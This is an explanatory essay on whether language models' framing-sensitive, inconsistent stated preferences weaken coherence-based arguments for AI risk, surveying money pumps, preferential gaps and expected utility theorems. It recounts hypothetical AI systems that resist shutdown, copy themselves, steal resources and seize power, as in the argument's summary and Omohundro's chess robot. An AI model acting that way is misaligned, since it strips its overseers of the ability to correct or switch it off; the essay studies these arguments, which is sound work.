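# Do inconsistent stated preferences in language models weaken coherence-based arguments for AI risk?

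## What is the dispute about?

Language models are programs that generate text. Researchers often try to learn what a model values by asking it about a dilemma or a pair of outcomes, but the answer can depend on the wording of the question. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge to their death would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, answered Yes in 7 out of 100 trials when asked whether the user should push, and in 92 when asked whether pushing is morally permissible.

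The two questions differ slightly. An act can be permissible without being advisable, so a careful person could consistently give both answers. But the model probably wasn't drawing this distinction. On the related trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley towards one person instead of five, it kept answering Yes even after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of Yes and No. The larger GPT-4o went from 14% to 99% Yes on the trolley problem with the same change from "should" to "permissible", but for a different reason. Most of its replies to the "should" version were refusals or evasions, and only 17% were a plain No.

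People draw opposite conclusions from results like these. One is that such a system has no goals to fear. A well-known argument for AI risk concerns systems that consistently pursue a wrong goal, and a program whose verdict flips with the phrasing does not seem to have a goal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' answers to cultural surveys reflect something stable about the model or depend on the survey's design, and found the surveys unreliable. Casper told TechCrunch, in a remark that MIT News reproduced, that his takeaway was that models are "imitators deep down". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reach a milder version of this view from different evidence. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example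 is an AI that sets out to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

The other conclusion is that nobody can trust such a system. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that trusting an agent requires some ability to predict its choice in one situation from its choice in another. Values that look reasonable in each case don't help if they do not fit together. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made the point more bluntly, asking what comfort there is in an extremely powerful machine with conflicting goals. The two conclusions are compatible, since a system could have no dangerous goals and still be unfit to run a power plant. Some researchers reject the premise both sides share, that models' preferences are incoherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues hold in *Utility Engineering* that large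 models do have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This draw is called sampling. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the probability of token $i$ as

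$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the token's score and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. Suppose that only the tokens "A" and "B" are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 that rises to 88%, at temperature 2 it falls to 62%, and as the temperature approaches zero the answer is always "A". So two runs of the same model on the same question can disagree although nothing about the model or the question has changed.

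Economists have long used the same formula for human choice. They assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility after some random disturbance, and they have to infer the utilities from the choices. Buchanan and Foster point out that with an open model, one can read the scores directly. But a score can be called a utility only if it stays the same when irrelevant things change.

A model's prompt is the text it receives. Developers usually put their own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, so the same question reaches the model with different surrounding text in different products. The scores come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust it to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and keep to a certain character. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?* endorses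 the view that a model is a blend of many possible characters after the first stage, and that post-training selects among them.

Random sampling is the easiest source of variation to deal with, since researchers can lower the temperature or average over many runs. Other sources change the scores:

- Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different place in the list can change the value a model attaches to it.
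- The answer word can matter too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using some tool was wise, then reversed the question so that No meant using it. Four of the 16 models they tested this way leaned so heavily towards the word "No" that this accounted for most of their apparent reluctance to act.
- *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) covers a test in which a model had to state which of two countries it preferred. Paraphrasing the request moved the answers far less than changing the setting, for instance from a news article to a Reddit post or a school essay.
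- Even the date can matter. Himmelreich put an identical question to an identical version of GPT-4o nine days apart, and the share of Yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the software around the model.

A model is sensitive to framing if its answer changes when the wording, order or setting changes but the options stay the same. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a standard example, a choice between treatment programmes for a deadly disease. One version says how many people a programme saves (100), and the other says how many die (200). Both describe the same programme if 300 people are ill.

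### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is the answer a model gives when someone asks it to compare outcomes or values. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what the model does or chooses in a concrete situation. The distinction comes from economics, where what people say in a survey often differs from what they buy.

Researchers usually collect stated preferences with forced-choice questions, which allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues present two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and put each pair to the model 20 times, ten times in each order. Repeating the question shows how firm a preference is, and swapping the order cancels out a fixed habit such as picking whichever option comes first. A model with only that habit would choose each outcome ten times, which looks like indifference.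 Because the model cannot answer "neither" or "it depends", it has to choose whether or not it has a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore also tracks how often models stay neutral when the question permits it.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) test revealed preferences by making the model carry out whatever it picks. If it chooses to sort the longer of two lists alphabetically, it has to sort that list. They reject the label "revealed" for experiments that only tell a model it is at the lever of an imaginary trolley, because the answer has no consequences. Buchanan and Foster, however, count a model's single-letter answer choosing between two hypothetical investment portfolios as a revealed preference, which it would not be by Wang and colleagues' standard.

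### Completeness, transitivity and utility

An agent's preferences are coherent if they obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Two axioms matter most here. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Take an apple, a pear and a quince. An agent that prefers the apple to each of the others, and is indifferent between the pear and the quince, has complete preferences, because every pair has a verdict. Now suppose it still prefers the apple to each of the others but has no view at all on the pear against the quince. That breaks completeness. Having no view sounds like indifference, but a small bribe separates them: add a coin to the pear. An indifferent agent now prefers the pear, because the coin tips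 the balance. An agent with a preferential gap had no preference before the coin and has none after it. Many people are in this position when they weigh two careers and find that a slightly higher salary settles nothing. (Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" for something else, namely whether the model replies with one of the permitted letters at all.)

Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers an apple to a pear and the pear to a quince also prefer the apple to the quince. If it prefers the quince to the apple instead, its preferences are circular. Ajayi and colleagues look for such circles in language models by improving one of the options. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved version A+ to A, should not prefer B to A+. In one of their comparisons, A is ten minutes of happiness for a human, A+ is ten minutes of greater happiness, and B is the rescue of an alligator.

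When preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. It assigns each outcome a number, with the higher number going to whichever of two outcomes the agent prefers. For the transitive agent above, 3 for apple, 2 for pear and 1 for quince would work. So would 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters when there is no uncertainty. No utility function can represent the circular preferences, because the apple's number would have to be larger than itself.

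The sizes of the utilities matter when outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and an expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose such an agent can have either a certain pear or a coin toss between an apple and a quince. If the apple, pear and quince have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, the same as the pear. If the apple's utility is 100 instead, the toss has an expected utility of 50.5, and the agent gambles. The theory's remaining axioms govern preferences over gambles of this kind.

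### The money pump

Circular preferences can cost an agent money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with the same three fruits, an apple (A), a pear (B) and a quince (C). The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it values each improvement at more than 1 unit of money. It starts with A and 10 units of money.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Item held | Money left |
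|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 10 |
| Gives A and 1 unit for C | Prefers C to A | C | 9 |
| Gives C and 1 unit for B | Prefers B to C | B | 8 |
| Gives B and 1 unit for A | Prefers A to B | A | 7 |

The agent approved of every trade, but it has its apple back and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can start again. This is called a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something it likes less than what it started with. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, would have refused the first offer. If it had started with C, it would have paid 1 unit for B and another for A, then stopped. It would have been 2 units poorer but had a fruit it prefers.

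A money pump works only if the agent keeps the same preferences and judges each offer on its own, without looking ahead. Buchanan and Foster note that a model exploited this way while trading on someone's behalf would lose that person's money.

### Three properties called coherence

Writers on AI use "coherence" for at least two properties besides preference coherence, and arguments can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

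Hägele and colleagues study the errors a model makes when it attempts the same task many times. They split the error into bias, the part that stays constant between attempts, and variance, the part that changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error incoherence is 0. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 is right on average, so its bias is 0, its variance is 4 and its error incoherence is 1. Both models have a total error of 4. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, so its error incoherence is 0.5.

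The measure is a ratio, so it does not reflect how often or how badly a model fails. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a hypothetical model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, which would score as almost perfectly incoherent while making hardly any errors. In the comments, a member of the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team member also agreed that other kinds of coherence, which the team had not studied, matter for AI safety too.

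Long-task coherence is the ability to keep working towards one goal through many steps. Finding a bug in a large program, for example, may take hundreds of actions, each of which must build on earlier ones. Several commenters had this kind of coherence in mind when they objected that AI companies are working hard to make their systems more coherent.

Evidence about one of these properties need not be evidence about the others. A program that answers every prompt with the letter "A" makes perfectly consistent errors, but it has no real preferences and cannot carry out a long task. A model might have circular preferences among fruits and still spend a day tracking down a software fault, because the work doesn't depend on how it ranks fruit. Another model could rank hundreds of outcomes without a cycle and still lose track of a task after fifty steps.

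### The risk argument

The coherence-based argument for AI risk runs as follows. Sufficiently capable systems will come to have coherent preferences, because incoherent ones would lead them to lose things they value. A system with coherent preferences acts like an expected utility maximiser, so it pursues its goals consistently across many situations and over long periods. In the final step, as Hägele and colleagues describe it, a system with superhuman abilities will pursue its goals even if they differ from the ones its developers intended, and it might seize power to achieve them.

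## Must an agent be coherent to avoid exploitation?

The idea that incoherent systems lose things they value seems to go back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wanted to know what a self-improving AI would become. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous, because unless its builders were very careful, it would stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

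Omohundro defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and energy. Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses and profit from them. That pressure makes firms and species more rational over time, but only where competitors are already exploiting a weakness. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove all its weaknesses before anyone exploited them, as long as the repairs didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that such a system would end up maximising expected utility.

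In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, extended the idea from circular preferences to trade-offs. He imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves about a hundred. An administrator who pays for the transplant and skips the training could save more lives with the same money. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life (apart from options too large for the budget), even if the administrator has never thought of one.

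The full argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is exploitable. Someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that leave it with a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximiser.
4. Expected utility maximisers tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because more resources help with almost any goal and an agent that is switched off can't pursue its goal at all.

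### What the theorems prove

People often back the claim about exploitability with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over gambles. Write $A \succ B$ for "the agent prefers A to B", $A \succsim B$ for "the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent", and $pA + (1-p)C$ for a gamble that yields A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For all A and B, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$.
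- **Transitivity.** If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- **Independence.** If $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ for every C and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin toss between an apple and a quince to a coin toss between a pear and a quince.
- **Continuity.** If $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$. However bad C is, the agent will accept some small risk of it for a chance of something better than B.

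The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A single preferential gap therefore rules out such a function.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern exploitation, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Thornley went through the results that people usually cite and found that none of them establishes that an agent must be coherent to avoid exploitation. Savage's theorem has the same form as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, and it doesn't concern exploitation either.

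Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent beliefs can be exploited, but they constrain only its beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to one, but not a reason to have complete preferences.

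The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must be coherent to avoid exploitation. It concerns policies, which are plans that specify an action for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. But the proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs such preferences.

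Thornley traces the error to Omohundro's 2007 paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, in which he tried to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness. Yudkowsky was more guarded and admitted in a footnote that the demonstrations were intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's title. He argued that every theorem has assumptions, and that it is easy to prove that if an agent can put a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that an agent without cycles need not be an expected utility maximiser. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

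### A money pump for preferential gaps

Having to choose does not make an agent's preferences complete, because the agent can pick arbitrarily between two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Many people would have no preference, and would still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar.

An experimenter can use the extra dollar to tell indifference from a preferential gap. The experimenter gives the agent the egg and offers to swap it for the album. If the agent accepts, the experimenter offers the egg plus a dollar in return for the album. An agent that was indifferent will accept again, so one that declines has a preferential gap. Forced-choice questions alone can't distinguish the two. A model that picks each of two outcomes ten times out of twenty might be indifferent or might have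 a gap, and to find out which, the researcher has to improve one outcome slightly and ask again.

A gap might let somebody exploit the agent. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus one dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B and then, if the agent accepts, to swap B for A−. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg.

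An agent with circular preferences that prefers the quince to its apple goes against its own preference if it refuses the quince. The agent with the egg can refuse either swap without going against any preference, so the loss is possible but avoidable. Thornley proposes a policy that always avoids it, under which the agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, the policy rules out A−, so the agent keeps the album. Keeping it doesn't go against the agent's preferences, since the agent doesn't prefer A− to the album.

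Thornley also shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Suppose the policy did require this when the agent had turned down A and had to choose between B and C. The agent likes B less than A, so the policy rules out B and leaves only C, which the agent likes even less than B. By transitivity, it also likes C less than A. Both options are then worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

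An agent that can't foresee the trades might still lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance, not its preferences. The policy also requires the agent to remember which options it turned down, and a language model may not remember them from one conversation to the next.

Thornley has a practical reason to defend gaps. An AI with a gap between shutting down and carrying on would have no preference for defeating its off switch, and Thornley has proposed building AI systems this way. If advanced agents inevitably got rid of their gaps, the design would fail.

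### Would an agent want to close its gaps?

The main published reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences would get rid of those gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and receive a few offers to change the topping. They accept a new topping only if both like it better.

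| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and they can get stuck with mushroom.

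David and John can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. With some probability, John gives up the right to veto anchovy in place of mushroom. With some other probability, David gives up the right to veto pepperoni in place of anchovy. They set the two probabilities so that they're as likely to end up with anchovy as before, but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to a complete ranking. They acknowledge that, oddly, David and John look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

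Thornley's answer builds on that oddity. If the friends know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, they can accept anchovy on the way to it, and they need no contract. If they can't see ahead, they never learn what they missed, so they have no reason to change. That leaves the case of a far-sighted designer or training process that shapes a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that this could close gaps, but only if some series of offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B will face one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In one, choosing A means missing a later chance of an improved A. In the other, choosing B means missing an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of missing an improvement is

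$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is. Training it always to choose A would gain nothing. With uneven odds it would help, and real environments rarely offer everything equally often, so this part of the reply still has some force.

Another worry is that Thornley's policy itself closes the gaps. Each time the agent picks something, it also rules something out, and after enough choices it might behave like an agent with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that a refined version of the policy protects agents with gaps both from losses their preferences compel and from losses their preferences merely permit, even when the agents are uncertain about what will happen. The paper also sets limits on how far the gaps can close when an agent faces choices it hadn't conceived of. If no new options appear, the gaps don't close at all.

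For agents that do know what choices they may face, Petersen's argument is more conceptual. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water arbitrarily picks the hay and starts walking toward it. We can then predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought that the rule completes all the agent's preferences at the start. Petersen and the commenter disagree partly about what counts as completing a preference.

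### Foresight does not rescue circular preferences

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most thorough defence of the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a weaker argument for continuity. He aims to show that rationality requires the axioms, which is different from predicting that an AI will obey them.

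The money pump meant to force a loss on an agent with preference gaps relies on a cautious principle that the agent should avoid any situation in which it could end up worse off and can't end up better off. A reasonable reply is that the agent may enter the situation and then choose well. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they are much weaker if gaps are acceptable.

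Circular preferences are harder to defend. The ordinary pump needs an agent that doesn't look ahead, and *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why it shouldn't consider the whole series and decline to start. But looking ahead doesn't always help. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that some pumps work on agents that reason backwards from the end. A pump of this kind goes as follows. The agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It holds an apple, and it would rather have the apple minus a coin than a pear. A trader announces three offers in advance:

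1. Pay a coin and keep the apple, and the trader leaves.
2. Otherwise, swap the apple for a pear, and the trader leaves.
3. Otherwise, either keep the apple for nothing or swap it for a quince.

At the last offer the agent would take the quince, because it prefers quinces to apples. The second offer is therefore a choice between a pear and a quince, and the agent would take the pear. The first offer is then a choice between a pear and the apple minus a coin, and the agent pays the coin. It pays to keep an apple it could have kept for nothing, even though it knew about every offer from the start.

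An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation if it is resolute, meaning that it picks the best plan at the outset (here, refusing every offer) and sticks to it. But at the last offer it has to turn down a quince that it prefers to its apple, and Gustafsson objects to resolute choice on these grounds. The objection matters less for predicting AI behavior, since a system might keep to its plans whether or not that is rational. In these trades, though, a resolute agent behaves just like one that prefers the apple to the quince, so an observer would see no sign of the cycle. An agent that follows Thornley's policy for preferential gaps never has to turn down an item it prefers to the one it holds.

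Resoluteness also matters for independence. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people's choices break the independence axiom. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the same two options, preceded by a coin toss that could leave them with nothing. If a switch starts on the $1 million option, someone with these preferences pays a penny before the toss to move it to the $5 million option and, if the toss goes well, another penny to move it back. A resolute person would stick with the first move and pay only once.

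### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even a perfect set of money pumps would show only that incoherent agents are exploitable in principle, and the argument needs more than that. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejects the argument as it stands. He first disputes the claim that every violation of the axioms is exploitable. The clearest counterexample is a violation of continuity. An AI that assigns infinite badness to some catastrophe would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 1% risk or even a 0.01% risk. That may look unwise, but the AI gets a lower risk for its penny and suffers no sure loss. On completeness, Bales disagrees with Thornley and suspects that the money pump succeeds, at least for modeling how an AI behaves, but he doesn't argue for this.

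Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation altogether. Developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all push AI towards competence, and exploitable preferences seem to interfere with competence. But many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member is consistent. For example, Alice and Bob might favour X over Y, Bob and Carol might favour Y over Z, and Carol and Alice might favour Z over X. Firms with such boards survive fierce competition, presumably because hardly anyone manages to exploit the circular preferences or because voting has other advantages.

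Coherence also offers only narrow protection. An inconsistency can be exploited only by someone who knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and controls the right goods, and a trader can still lie to a coherent AI. Exact expected utility maximisation takes more computation than any system has when the possibilities are described finely enough, and effort spent on making preferences consistent could go towards something else, such as understanding the stock market. Even an AI that designs its own successor might hesitate to make it coherent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a successor without the cycle must lack one of those preferences. The successor might then pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse.

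Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which Bales attributes to Yudkowsky, had already allowed for some of this. It predicts only that humans won't be able to foresee costly inconsistencies in a highly optimised agent. Harmless inconsistencies might remain, and so might harmful ones in a system that got its power from huge amounts of computation and couldn't modify itself. The article also warns developers not to rest a safety plan on the assumption that advanced AI will be coherent.

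Bales thinks the argument still supports a weaker claim, that AI will tend to come closer to expected utility maximisation than it otherwise would, mostly in situations that it often meets and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise treats the argument as one about pressure.

### Does any behaviour maximise something?

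Shah's best-known objection applies even if advanced AI does maximise expected utility. As AI Impacts summarise it, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to be the victim of a money pump, but it may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it got what it wanted each time. If the utility function can be anything, predicting that an AI will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the AI will resist shutdown.

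The usual reply is to limit which utility functions count. Yudkowsky's hospital example works because the administrator cares only about lives. Once we specify that an agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, paying three pennies to trade its way back to the fruit it started with is a loss. We can also consider what the agent would do in situations it didn't face. If it values a banana most at one o'clock, it should refuse to swap a banana for an apple then, and anyone can test this by offering the swap. Counterfactual choices aren't enough alone, because a strange enough utility function could reward the agent for whatever it would do in every situation. But if we also specify what the agent cares about, the claim that it is coherent can turn out false.

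Shah accepts that coherence constrains behavior under assumptions like these, but objects to arguments that infer dangerous goals from intelligence alone. Shah thinks an argument for AI risk must also explain why an AI would have goals, and that there are plausible explanations that don't depend on coherence. Bales reaches a similar conclusion and suggests which goals would matter. An AI that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, could always use more resources and would lose a great deal by shutting down. The claim that an AI would seek resources and avoid shutdown therefore depends on how widely its goals extend across places and times.

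The same choice affects what counts as an inconsistency in a language model. A model that prefers whichever outcome is listed first is coherent if its utilities can depend on the order. Researchers who call it inconsistent are reasonably assuming that the order shouldn't matter.

### Which inconsistencies leave an agent exploitable?

Suppose we do fix what the agent cares about. Circular preferences then leave it exploitable unless it can stick to a plan against its own preferences, and some less obvious patterns do too. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic pump covers only cycles in which every preference is strict. Take an agent that is indifferent between an apple and a pear, and between a pear and a quince, but prefers the apple to the quince. A trader can add a cent to each swap that leaves it indifferent. The agent gives up its apple for a pear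 and a cent, and the pear for a quince and another cent. It then pays ten cents to get the apple back, if it likes apples that much better than quinces, and is eight cents poorer. (Gustafsson extended the pump to such cases in a different way, by replacing the fruits with lotteries.)

The trick works because a cent is enough to move an indifferent agent. If the agent had gaps instead of indifference, it could refuse the swaps with or without the cent. So the condition an agent needs, which economists call Suzumura consistency, is weaker than the four axioms. Under this condition, if the agent considers each option in a chain at least as good as the next, and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next, the chain can't lead back to its first option. Petersen shows that an agent that meets this condition and chooses sensibly among its options never faces a series of trades with certain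 outcomes that its preferences compel it to accept at a loss. This holds even if the agent looks only one trade ahead, and however many gaps its preferences have.

Gaps can still lead to odd choices under uncertainty. Suppose an agent with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album must choose between two tickets for a coin toss. The first pays the egg on heads and the album on tails. The second pays the album plus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The second ticket gives the same chances of egg and album, plus a dollar. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two payouts, so it might see nothing wrong with taking the first ticket. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires taking the second. An agent that takes the first gives up the extra dollar, though it never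 gets a payout it likes less than the one it would have got from the second.

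## What could make an inconsistent system more coherent?

Incentives might push an AI toward coherence, even though no theorem implies that it must become coherent. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes some of what it values, which gives the agent, its makers and its competitors reasons to act. Grace claims only that such incentives exist and make coherent systems more likely.

Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't refute this weaker claim, because a pressure can make some behaviour far more common without ruling anything out. Grace adds that an agent can look coherent from the outside and still have a reason to change. Suppose an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to evenings only. The owner now pays $6 for no more than the $5 membership offered.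 To an observer, the assistant might look coherent, as if it likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money it cares about.

### Three routes to coherence

An inconsistent system might make itself more coherent, but only if it notices the inconsistency, cares about it and can change itself. A language model in ordinary use can't change itself, because a conversation doesn't alter its weights, the numbers that training sets. It may notice and correct a contradiction in its answers, then make the same mistake in the next conversation.

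Designers and selection could also make a system more coherent. The system doesn't even need preferences, as long as its makers have some and can modify it. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays. It is coherent by its own standards, since a red ball on a Tuesday can count as a different good. But suppose it buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, when its owner would refuse to pay $13. Together they have done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to fix the AI, although the AI has no reason to fix itself.

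The last route is competition, since coherent agents waste less and so may end up with more resources or more copies of themselves. This requires rivals, and the waste must be large enough to affect who wins. Bales's example of firms that survive with circular preferences suggests that it often isn't.

Pressure towards coherence matters for AI risk only if it limits where reform can lead, because an agent whose only wish is to twitch on the ground in one exact sequence is also perfectly coherent. Grace guesses that reform rarely ends there, because an agent will probably stay close to where it started and just become less conflicted. If it used to accept any price between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it might settle on twelve, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. An agent that no longer works against itself also gets more of what it wants, so pressure towards coherence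 probably also makes agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### Is the pressure strong enough to matter?

After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, which is a difficulty for the argument that inconsistent systems tend to become more coherent. Grace concedes this, but notes that computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer, and that social animals may benefit from some inconsistency, such as hypocrisy. An agent that is being exploited may also find it easier to stop trading with the exploiter than to change its preferences. Nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and Grace doesn't claim to know.

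The pressure for self-reform also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences, so it can't explain why a system would have goals in the first place, which was Shah's complaint. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accordingly uses coherence only as a reason to expect that systems with some goals will pursue them more strongly over time. Grace's separate reasons to expect goals at all are the economic value of goal-directed systems and the effects of training. Shah accepts that this smaller role for coherence makes sense but, like Grace, doesn't know how large the effect is.

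Another objection is that an incoherent agent may have no reason to prefer coherence. Suppose an agent values an apple at $2 in some comparisons and $1 in others. It trades $2 for an apple, then trades the apple for $1, and minds neither trade. It has lost a dollar, which it considers bad when it compares the two sums directly, but the preferences behind the trades imply that it is no worse off. It could correct those preferences or conclude that a dollar more or less doesn't matter. With enough contradictions of this kind, it could approve of almost any change, including one that made it less coherent.

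Grace admits it isn't clear that such an agent should want to reform by its own standards, and relies on the observation that in practice people often do. That is a reasonable basis for a prediction, but the outcome then depends on how the agent happens to resolve conflicts. An agent with circular preferences among three fruits can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each repair leaves it with a different favourite. Finding a consistent ranking gets harder with many options, and a commenter on *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* (2023) suspected that it is computationally difficult in general. Designers are better placed to choose a repair, because they can judge the repairs by their own preferences.

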